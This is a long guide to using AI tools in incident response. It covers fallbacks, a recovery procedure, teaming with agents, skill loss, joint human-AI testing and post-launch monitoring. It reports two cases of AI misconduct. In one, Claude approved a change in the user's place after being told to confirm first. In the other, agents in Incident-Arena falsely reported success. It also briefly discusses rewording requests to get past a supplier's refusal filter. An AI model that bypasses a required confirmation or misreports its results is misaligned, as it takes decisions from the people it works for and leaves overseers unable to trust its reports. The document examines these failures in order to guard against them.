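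Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) that responders cannot have tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" or suppliers flagging their accounts during an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has a reason to argue this, but the practical advice does not depend on his view of regulation. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, teams choose and check a model that runs on their own machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

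An outage can also make a tool unavailable just when a team needs it. During the first hours of the AWS outage, some customers could not sign in to manage their systems, and the support request page also failed. AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could continue the recovery. An incident tool that runs on the same cloud service as the online shop will probably fail when the shop does.

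A fallback is useful only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the main tool. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If the same network fault causes every failure, both are down together 1% of the time, and the fallback adds nothing. Two models behind one supplier's filter will also tend to refuse the same requests.

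A partial refusal may be harder to notice than a complete one. An agent that analyses 17,000 events in batches might leave out the batches that a filter blocked and still produce a summary that seems complete. The team should compare the number of events it submitted with the number the tool accounts for, and treat any missing events as unexamined. It should also limit how long it will try to get around a refusal, perhaps to two attempts or five minutes. Repeatedly rewording requests takes time away from the incident, and some suppliers may suspend the account.

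### A recovery procedure

Any responder should be able to start the recovery without first proving that the tool is wrong. They need only see that a predicted improvement has not happened, a new symptom has followed one of the tool's actions, two sources conflict, or expected output is missing.

1. Pause the tool. It should take no new actions, but its existing changes should stay in place for now, because some of them may be keeping the service up. Save its record of what it did.
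2. Return to the raw evidence. Open the original logs and graphs, and list what a person has confirmed. Treat everything that rests only on the tool's word as unknown, including its reports of success and its searches that found nothing.
3. Undo the tool's changes, starting with the latest, and watch the service after each one. If a change is plainly doing harm, undo it before looking at anything else. If a change is offsetting the fault, keep it until the team has something to replace it.
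4. Seek an independent hypothesis. Give the evidence to someone who has not read the tool's diagnosis, and ask what could explain it. Another language model can help, but only if it gets the raw evidence too, since a summary from the first tool may contain the mistake.
5. Switch to the prepared fallback. This might be another model, a script or a person with a runbook. The team should have tried it on a past incident, and it should run outside the systems most likely to fail or to have an intruder in them.

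Suppose the shop's tool concludes that the payment provider has failed, moves all payments to a second provider at 14:20 and predicts recovery by 14:25. At 14:25 a third of payments still fail, and some customers complain that the shop has charged them twice. The commander pauses the tool. An engineer checks the first provider's records and finds that it had been accepting payments all along, so the shop switches back to it. This prevents new double charges, but the customers already charged twice still need refunds, so a second engineer starts a list of them. A colleague who has seen only the failed orders notices that they all used a discount code. The release at 13:40 had changed how the shop handles those codes, so the team follows the runbook to undo it.

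When to restart the tool depends on why it went wrong. AWS switched automatic failover back on at 2:09 that afternoon, shortly after its servers had recovered, because the failover had been reacting to misleading health checks. But it turned off the DNS automation worldwide and plans to keep it off until engineers have fixed the fault in the program's own logic. The shop's tool had accurate payment records and still wrongly identified the provider as the cause, so it should stay limited to read-only access until it can correctly diagnose a replay of this incident several times in a row.

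## Keeping responders informed and in practice

The online shop's team recovered from its tool's wrong diagnosis because the responders knew what the tool had changed and could still find the pattern in the failed orders by hand. Dividing the work makes both harder. Responders have to spend time keeping track of the tool from the first incident. They also get less practice at the tasks it takes over, though the effect on their skills may not show for years.

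### What responders need from a teammate

People who work together usually agree, without saying so, to pursue a shared goal and to warn each other before dropping out. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) calls this agreement the Basic Compact. Teammates also have to predict what the others will do, redirect them when priorities change, and work constantly to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. In an army exercise that the researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander called one of his staff because he wasn't sure that person had seen it.

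Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, set two basic requirements for machines. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Reed makes a similar point about incidents, where an engineer can ask a colleague what they are looking at, then pull them away to something more urgent. Reed argues that automation can act alone but that nobody can question or redirect it this way.

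His claim applies better to scripts than to current AI agents, because an engineer can usually interrupt an agent with a question or a new instruction. But the agent may not follow the instruction. In one of Reed's cases, someone asked Claude to add a translation for a piece of text and to confirm before changing the wording. Claude passed the work to a second agent and then approved the result in the user's place, which caused an incident. A required confirmation, like a tool's other limits, needs to be enforced outside the model.

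An agent's answer about what it is doing can also be wrong, as with the false reports of success in Incident-Arena. An automatic log of its searches and commands is more dependable. Predicting the agent's next step is even harder because its behaviour varies from run to run. If there is time, the team can require the agent to post each change a minute before making it.

Teammates also direct each other's attention, which AI tools can do badly. Reed describes a tool that joined an incident channel uninvited after a responder had written to confirm that two colleagues were away until 7:40. It searched the company's documents and suggested that both were away and would be back soon. Designers usually control such interruptions with fixed alarm thresholds, but Klein and colleagues warn that these tend to trigger too early or too late. A team could instead let the tool post in the main channel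 only when it has changed something, is near one of its limits, or has found evidence against the current explanation of the incident.

### The cost of each extra participant

In *Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (2019), her Ohio State University study of software outages, Laura Maguire describes one in which five responders were checking logs and graphs a minute after it began. In under seven minutes, they proposed eight explanations and discarded five. After ten minutes, ten people were involved. They had asked three other services' support teams for help and were answering users in a channel of 4,700.

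Before a new responder can help, somebody has to work out which skills are missing, find and reach someone who has them, arrange access and explain the situation. These steps take little effort on an ordinary day, but in an outage they fall to people who are already overloaded. If five people join in the first half-hour and each needs a three-minute briefing from the incident commander, briefings take half of the commander's time. Newcomers can read the chat instead, but they have to scroll through many messages to find the decisions and the explanations still under investigation.

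Teams adapt by opening side channels, where a few people can diagnose the problem without interruption. Reviewers often treat this as a breach of procedure and try to stop it. Maguire would allow the side channels and have their progress reported to everyone else. She also argues that the incident commander can become a bottleneck, because one person has to follow the details of a fast-moving incident while directing everybody. In her talk *How Many Is Too Much?*, she hints that teams may want to rethink the role. Her cases show how the bottleneck forms, but they don't compare teams with and without a commander. A team that gave up the role would still need somebody to decide who may make which changes.

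An AI tool could reduce this work, for instance by posting a one-line update from each side channel in the main one, but it also adds work. Two colleagues share the effort of working together, whereas people have to configure a tool, learn how it works, manage its access and keep up with its new features. Maguire suggests that a team might hesitate to work with a human colleague who needed that much effort to remain useful.

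### What automatic summaries leave out

Language models are a natural choice for briefing people. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested models on the summary that analysts write for stakeholders, auditors and legal experts at the end of an investigation. The experiments involved 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the models wrote alone omitted critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%, so between 42% and 77% had at least one of these faults, depending on the overlap. When analysts worked with the models, they needed less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

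Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but no model receives all the relevant information. Reed recalls an incident that happened because somebody came back from holiday. A model summarising the logs and the chat would be unlikely to mention that.

Omissions are also harder to catch than errors. Anyone who checks a summary against the record can find a false statement, but usually only someone who worked on the incident will notice what is missing. Responders who have just joined depend on the summary most and are least able to check it. It therefore makes sense, during an incident as well as afterwards, for the tool to draft the timeline and for a responder who has been there from the start to add what it missed.

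### A handover for someone who joins late

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an AI tool at Amazon Web Services that posts a structured report on every support ticket. The report lists the problem, each step the tool took and its result, the cause with a confidence level and evidence, the recommended actions, how to verify the repair, and links. This is a good start for a tool that only gives advice, but someone who joins after a tool has acted also needs to know what it changed, what nobody has checked, and who is doing what. The tool's explanation should come last, because a newcomer who reads it first may look mainly for evidence that supports it.

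Suppose an engineer joins the shop's incident at 14:27, two minutes after payments should have recovered.

| Part of the handover | Entry at 14:27 |
|---|---|
| Harm now | A third of payments are failing, and some customers report double charges |
| Confirmed by a person | The failure rate, from the order records |
| Changes so far | At 14:20 the tool moved all payments to the second provider. The switch is still in place, and an engineer can reverse it |
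| Ruled out | Nothing yet |
| Not checked | The first provider's records and the 13:40 release |
| Who is doing what | The commander has paused the tool, and one engineer is listing double charges |
| The newcomer's task | Find out whether the first provider was accepting payments before 14:20 |
| The tool's explanation | The first provider failed. The tool predicted recovery by 14:25, but payments did not recover |

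The tool's log can supply the times and changes, but a person should write the confirmed findings and the task. If the team wants the newcomer's independent opinion, it should leave out the last row. If the first version takes the commander three minutes and each update takes one, briefing five newcomers takes seven minutes instead of 15.

### Telling the incident commander

Reed asks anyone who uses AI during an incident to tell the incident commander what they are using it for. Had the commander known this in the code-translation case, they could have looked for someone who knew Go.

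The commander also needs to know whether responders who agree reached their conclusions separately. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 30% chance that the database is at fault. Assume an engineer or an AI tool would blame the database 80% of the time if it were at fault, and 20% of the time if it were not. When one engineer blames the database, the chance rises to 63%. When a second engineer independently agrees, it rises to 87%. If both engineers passed on the same tool's answer, the commander should still put the chance at 63%.

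People may hide their use of AI if they expect blame for it, so the rule to announce it should apply to everyone and imply no criticism. Reed doesn't consider information from AI better or worse, but he wants to know its source. The announcement can be as short as "AI is translating the fix into Go, and nobody here can review Go". Responders already talk this way, as in the examples "I'm checking the logs" and "I'm going to kill the jobs" from Maguire's slides on coordination. One announcement can cover an engineer's searches for the whole incident, but every diagnosis, piece of code or customer message from an AI tool needs its own label.

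### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial its human operator may be. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. They also expect people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. But people lose manual skills they don't use. To devise a new strategy, they must also know the system well, and they learn it largely by working on it.

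The first people to supervise an automated system can cope because they used to do the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her warning to security staff, who may learn to operate powerful agents without learning enough about the underlying systems to step in when the agents fail.

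Suppose five engineers handle 100 incidents a year, 80 routine and 20 hard, and an AI tool takes over 70 of the routine ones. Each engineer's share falls from 20 incidents to six, and two thirds of the remaining incidents are hard, compared with a fifth before. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), a report on an industry discussion, calls this the leftover principle. It adds that engineers may lack context because they join an incident after the tool has done much of the investigation.

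The university security centre that Banstola and colleagues studied relied on skills that analysts had built up without an AI companion. The researchers offered the companion only to those of the centre's ten analysts whom managers considered more experienced, because they would be less likely to miss its mistakes. This sensible precaution left the newer analysts doing the lookups by hand. If the centre later gives everyone the companion, new analysts will need another way to get that practice.

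In 2023 Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI. By Reed's account, she argues that AI copes poorly with new situations and lacks a model of cause and effect. She also argues that as AI becomes more capable, people understand it less and pay less attention, so it is harder for them to tell when to step in. They also find it harder to judge how far to trust AI that communicates more naturally. Reed adds that a colleague's tone of voice often reveals doubt, whereas an AI tool sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

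Endsley's first point is the most dated, as Claude showed when it diagnosed an unfamiliar problem by tracing server errors to thousands of fraudulent accounts. Her other points become more serious as tools improve. An engineer who reads 20 diagnoses a year will see about seven mistakes a year if the tool is wrong a third of the time, but only one about every five years if it is wrong 1% of the time. With the more accurate tool, the engineer gets almost no practice at recognising mistakes.

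### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined several centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Experienced doctors working without the AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

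Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only 19 doctors. It also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope. Neither adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The figures are consistent with skill loss, but a change in patients could also have produced them.

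Evidence from office work is weaker because it relies on self-reports. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), many recruiters described reluctance or difficulty in doing tasks by hand after using AI. One said of reviewing résumés manually, "I'm not going to read that." Reluctance alone could delay an incident response almost as much as inability when the tool is down. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice how far their own skills have declined, so a team can't rely on its engineers' own judgment of whether they could still manage without the tool.

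*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers the loss of an existing skill relatively easy to detect, because earlier assessments show what the person could do. A newcomer who never learned the skill has no such record. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, quotes a concession from Anthropic that productivity gains may leave junior engineers without the "skills necessary to validate AI-written code". It also cites payroll data showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% between its 2022 peak and September 2025. Whatever the cause, a company that hires fewer junior engineers will have fewer experienced ones later.

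### Tools that teach

AI can also help people learn. A randomised trial by Kestin, Miller and colleagues, cited in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), found that AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. The same paper cites Liu, Christian and colleagues, who report that AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance. The two results are compatible if assistance does the task for people and tutoring makes them do it themselves.

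*EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a security exercise that works more like tutoring. In about 90 minutes, students investigate simulated alerts and question five AI colleagues, each with a different role. The network specialist, for example, can discuss unusual connections but not who owns an account. The colleagues point students to relevant records but are not allowed to reveal whether an attack is real. Fifty students from three classes rated their own ability higher afterwards, but gains on a ten-question test varied between classes. The study had no comparison group and tested no working analysts. A responder who gains confidence without knowledge may be more dangerous, so a drill should record what people do as well as how ready they feel.

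D'Antonio and Xie tried to keep a team's written knowledge current. Eight on-call engineers used their tool on 232 tickets over 17 weeks. In the first phase, the tool searched the runbook and logs and posted an assessment of each new ticket in a median of 36 seconds. In the second phase, another agent also reviewed each resolved ticket. It compared the first assessment with what the engineers had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit for an engineer to review.

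The study's text gives 28 runbook edits in total, but its weekly counts add up to 49. The table uses the weekly counts.

| | First phase | Second phase, with suggested edits |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook edits | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per 100 tickets | 36 | 14 |
| Growth in the runbook's word count | 23% | 8% |
| Average time an alarm ticket stayed open | 4.2 days | 4.7 days |

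Engineers made fewer edits to the runbook once the agent began suggesting them. They may have already filled the obvious gaps, or been too busy, since weekly tickets nearly doubled. D'Antonio and Xie see a downward trend in resolution times, but alarm tickets stayed open slightly longer on average in the second phase. The study had no period without the tool for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements are not convincing proof. They do report that team leads found the runbook easier to maintain and that new members learned procedures faster from the tool's step-by-step suggestions.

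One incident in the study closely fits Bainbridge's argument. A faulty internal library caused a problem that no document covered, and the tool retrieved a loosely related page that didn't help. The on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition and then wrote a new runbook page. Teams can record what they know in runbooks, but someone still has to solve the problems the runbooks don't cover.

### A practice schedule

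*AI as Teammate* recommends restoring lost skill by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. None of these studies tested how often responders need to practise, so a team has to start with a guess and adjust it. The team of five engineers might begin with this schedule.

| Practice | How often | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Incident by hand | Every fifth routine incident, if it does little harm and happens in working hours | The engineer writes down a cause before seeing the tool's answer, or gets that answer after 20 minutes |
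| Drill without the tool | One hour a month | A colleague recreates a past incident in a test system, and the others respond |
| Late takeover | Every third drill | The tool has already made two changes, and the engineers start from a handover |
| Rotation | Monthly | Engineers swap services and take turns as incident commander |
| Written review | After every serious incident | An engineer explains what happened, using the tool only to check times and collect records |

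The engineers should practice on incidents where a delay does little harm. If they take 20 minutes longer than the tool, the delay would add $10,000 to the cost of a payment outage that costs $500 a minute, but only $100 to that of a slow internal report that costs $5 a minute, which is a reasonable price for practice.

Under the schedule, each engineer works about three incidents by hand and does 12 drills a year. With the six incidents that the tool leaves to each engineer, the total is 21, close to the 20 they handled before. The drills take 84 hours of the team's time a year, including two hours to prepare each one. Working the team's 14 incidents by hand adds about seven hours if each takes half an hour longer. If the tool saves one hour on each of the 56 routine incidents it still handles, the practice takes 35 hours more than the tool saves. Shorter outages may still justify the tool.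 If they don't, the team could hold drills every two months, which would reduce the practice to 49 hours a year, less than the 56 hours saved.

Doubling the on-call rotation to ten engineers would give everyone fewer nights on call, but each engineer would handle only three real incidents a year, so drills would matter more. Newcomers should work routine incidents by hand, with a colleague available, before they start using the AI tool.

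Writing the review is also practice, because an engineer who has to explain an outage learns how the system behaves. Reed thinks an AI summary reflects what came up most often in the record, while a good review finds what nobody saw at the time. When a colleague wanted AI to write and file every review, Reed said the team might as well not do them.

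## Testing people and tools together

A well-practised team can still do badly with an accurate tool. The result depends on what people do when they disagree with the tool, and testing the team or the tool alone doesn't show that.

### Why separate scores do not predict the joint score

Suppose an engineer diagnoses 80 of 100 past incidents correctly, a tool diagnoses 90, and they keep any answer they agree on. If the engineer is also wrong about every incident the tool gets wrong, the two together can get at most 90 right, however well they settle their disagreements. If they are never wrong about the same incident, they could get all 100 right, or only 70 if they choose the wrong answer every time they disagree.

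*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) classifies each case by whether the person's own answer, the tool's answer and the final decision were right. The table uses invented figures to show one way the 100 incidents could turn out.

| Engineer's own answer | Tool's answer | Incidents | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
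| Right | Right | 74 | 74 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With the tool, the engineer gets 89 right. That is better than 80 alone but slightly worse than copying the tool's answers, because the engineer corrects two of its mistakes but overrules three of its right answers. The pair does better than the tool alone only if the engineer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Campagner and colleagues also describe a "dominance trap", in which users correct a tool less because it is much more accurate than they are, so the pair loses the benefit of their judgement.

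Experiments suggest that people and AI together often perform worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combining the two improved performance when people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better.

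One reason is that people have few chances to correct a strong model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. When people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

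Seeing the tool's answer can also keep people from catching errors they would have caught on their own. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people working without AI assistance were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items. People who had AI assistance corrected fewer of its errors. A team therefore can't learn how often its engineers will catch the tool's errors by testing the engineers alone.

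### The nurse experiment

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University ran the most detailed test of this problem in a safety-critical job. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and describe it in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely.

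Every case came with the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI tool added:

- nothing
- a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a ten-point scale. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to the others. Participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

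A fall of more than 100% is possible because the researchers measured the change in concern against how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, the average rating is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for the rest, a gap of three points. An improvement of 60% raises the concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A fall of 100% lowers it by three points, to 4, the same as for a stable patient without AI. A fall of 120% lowers it to 3.4, which is below the stable patient's rating. These ratings are invented, and the researchers' article explains the measure only in a chart caption, but this is the natural reading of the caption.

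Averaging the two extremes can hide serious failures. If nine predictions in ten were very good and the tenth very misleading, with a typical gain of 60% and a typical loss of 108%, average performance would rise by about 43%. The tool would look like a clear success, even though the nurses would be unable to recognise an emergency in one patient in ten.

Annotations alone influenced participants in the same direction as the predictions, but less strongly. Adding them to a prediction made no significant difference, even when they did not support it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away", Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A team should therefore not expect evidence displayed beside a wrong verdict to keep responders from being misled. The experiment did not test showing the evidence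 before the verdict.

Scored separately, the nurses and the algorithm looked like a good match. The algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy without it. But when it gave misleading predictions on those cases, the nurses got them wrong too. The researchers' analysis suggests that the nurses could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers think the algorithm changed how the nurses assessed patients, and they reject the explanation that the nurses were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to it.

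The main limitation is that most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. Adjusting for clinical experience does not solve this, because hardly anyone in the sample had much of it. The ten cases also included few very good or very misleading predictions, so the size of the effect may depend on those particular patients. The tools were custom-built to resemble products in use. Participants also only rated their concern, whereas a moderately worried nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient.

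The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation coped much better with unsafe advice, but they had more experience and gave their own answer first. So a team can't assume its own responders will resemble either group.

### Joint Activity Testing, step by step

The nurse experiment is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that the Ohio State researchers have developed since 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that it measures how people and a machine perform together as the situation gets harder. Plotting performance against difficulty shows whether their performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. The researchers call this kind of collapse brittleness.

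They also hope to use the plots to predict performance on cases harder than any they tested. That is ambitious, because a trend from easier cases could miss a sudden collapse. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the field, calls the work promising but "not yet definitive". The university also offers the method for commercial use (Ohio State University, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*). Still, the basic procedure doesn't depend on the prediction, and most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants. An incident team could adapt the procedure as follows.

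1. **Choose cases across the range of difficulty.** Take about 20 past incidents that the participants did not work on. An engineer who won't take part ranks them beforehand, for example by the number of causes and affected services. Include some that the tool finds hard and people find easy.
2. **Prepare good, poor and misleading output for each case.** The good version gives the right diagnosis, the poor one is vague or incomplete, and the misleading one confidently names the wrong cause. Mistakes the tool made in earlier replays are better than invented ones, because they show how it really goes wrong. Add a version with no output for comparison.
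3. **Rotate the versions.** Each engineer sees an incident only once, and different engineers get different versions of it. Otherwise the good output might happen to come with the easy incidents.
4. **Impose realistic deadlines.** If the commander usually has ten minutes to decide, allow ten, and send the messages and questions that would arrive in that time. Hold any untimed sessions with other engineers, since Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against a clock stayed fast after it disappeared.
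5. **Use the same screen as in live work.** If the live tool shows its diagnosis immediately, the test should too, and the cases without output will show how engineers do on their own.
6. **Report each group separately.** Record the final decision and when the engineer made it. A mistake counts as caught only if the engineer stops it before the action would have run.

The results might look like this, again with invented figures for the share of right decisions.

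| | No output | Good output | Poor output | Misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine incidents | 90% | 96% | 88% | 70% |
| Hard incidents | 55% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Suppose that in live use 90% of the tool's output is good, 6% is poor and 4% is misleading. Engineers with the tool would then be right on about 76% of hard incidents, compared with 55% without it. The tool is worth having, but the team needs safeguards for the cases in the last column. The team might require a second engineer for hard incidents, or hide the tool's diagnosis when the incident involves several services.

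In AI Frontiers, the researchers warn against assuming that correcting the tool's mistakes on the tested incidents solves the problem, because no test covers every way a tool can fail and a correction can introduce new faults. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the shop's engineers review work containing 40 planted errors under a deadline and catch 24. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

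The precision needed depends on the decision. The approval rule compares the loss reviewers prevent, (1 − p)rC, with the harm the incident does while they review. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time, a wrong action costs $200,000, and the delay costs $5,000.

| Catch rate | Loss that reviewers prevent | Net benefit of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (low end) | about $4,500 | −$500 |
| 60% (measured) | $6,000 | $1,000 |
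| 74% (high end) | about $7,400 | $2,400 |

Approval is worthwhile if reviewers catch more than half of the errors. The interval includes catch rates above and below half, so the test is too small to show whether approval is worthwhile.

If the engineers caught 60 of 100 errors, the interval would start just above 50%. But a team whose true rate is 60% would have only about an even chance of doing that well. For an 80% chance of a clear answer, the test would need about 200 planted errors. If one output in five is wrong, that means reviewing 1,000 outputs, or about 170 hours of work at ten minutes each. A lower, more realistic share of errors would make the test longer. A higher share would shorten it, but responders who keep finding mistakes grow suspicious and catch more than they would in live work.

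Even the range of 45 to 74% is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 40 errors were independent. If eight engineers reviewed five errors each, and some engineers are much more careful than others, the results are partly repeated measurements of the same people. If the correlation between results from the same engineer is 0.2, the 40 errors provide only as much information as about 22 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 40 to 77%.

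The team may be able to settle the question without a larger test by shortening approval. If the outage costs $500 a minute, the $5,000 delay lasts ten minutes. Cutting approval to seven minutes would reduce the cost to $3,500. Reviewers would then need to catch only 35% of errors to justify the delay, which is below the low end of the wider interval. The team would have to check that reviewers still catch as many errors in the shorter time.

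The test must also include correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. If reviewers reject 10% of the correct actions and each rejection prolongs the outage by 20 minutes, the rejections cost an average of $950 per action, which would cancel nearly all of the $1,000 benefit at the measured catch rate.

### What to track after launch

A test before launch covers only one version of the tool and one group of engineers, and both will change. Four measures show whether the work is still divided well.

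| Measure | How to collect it | What can make it look too good |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Plant errors in drills and in requests where a delay does little harm | Responders learn to recognise the planted errors |
| Time to notice an error | Log when the output appeared and when someone first questioned it | The team leaves out errors that nobody noticed |
| Time to mitigation | Compare similar incidents with and without the tool, chosen at random if possible | Responders use the tool mainly on easy incidents |
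| Whether saved minutes go to analysis | Count the rival explanations tested in each incident and the hours spent on prevention | The team relies on people's estimates of time saved |

If errors are planted in live requests, the program that runs the tool's commands must recognise the planted commands and refuse to run them, even if an engineer approves. Planting one error per engineer each month gives a team of five 60 results a year. With that sample size, a catch rate of 60% one year would have to change by about 18 points the next before chance became an unlikely explanation. A small team should therefore pool its results with other teams, or hold a concentrated test whenever the supplier changes the model.

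The median time to notice an error can fall even when the team notices fewer errors. Suppose engineers notice five errors after 2, 4, 6, 20 and 40 minutes, a median of six minutes. If they later miss the two slowest altogether, the median falls to four. The team should therefore report the number of unnoticed errors alongside the median. For time to mitigation, it should also report the slowest tenth of incidents, because a tool can shorten most incidents but make a few much longer by leading people to investigate the wrong cause.

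Logs are a more reliable measure of time saved than people's memories. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Current tools may well be faster, but people could still misjudge how much time they save.

There is no agreed standard for this kind of monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in 2025. Questions about how people use AI systems made up a larger share of the issues raised at the workshops than of those raised in the papers, and the researchers suggest that the subject may be underexplored. One participant wanted to know how AI works with people over time, including "joint human-AI performance".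 Others asked how to record changes in users' behaviour as they get used to a system.

Rao and colleagues report several limits of human checking. It is hard to expand as quickly as an organisation can roll out a tool, and people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of what they monitor. Keeping a person involved also raises costs. Pop-up surveys are a poor substitute, since most users ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy. The right answers needed to judge live output often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never become available. A live catch rate therefore covers only the errors that somebody eventually found, which is another reason to plant known errors.

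The researchers leave open how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. They record what practitioners find difficult but don't test any solution. For an incident team, a sensible split is for software to log times and actions and for people to judge a small sample of outputs. If two engineers each review 20 outputs a month at ten minutes per output, the reviews take less than seven hours in total.

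Workshop participants also wanted baselines, and thresholds that trigger a review. The shop should collect all the measures it can for a few months before launch, because it can't reconstruct them afterwards. It should also decide in advance what it will change in response to each result. For instance, if the catch rate is clearly below 50%, the team might replace the ten-minute approval with a trial on a few servers.
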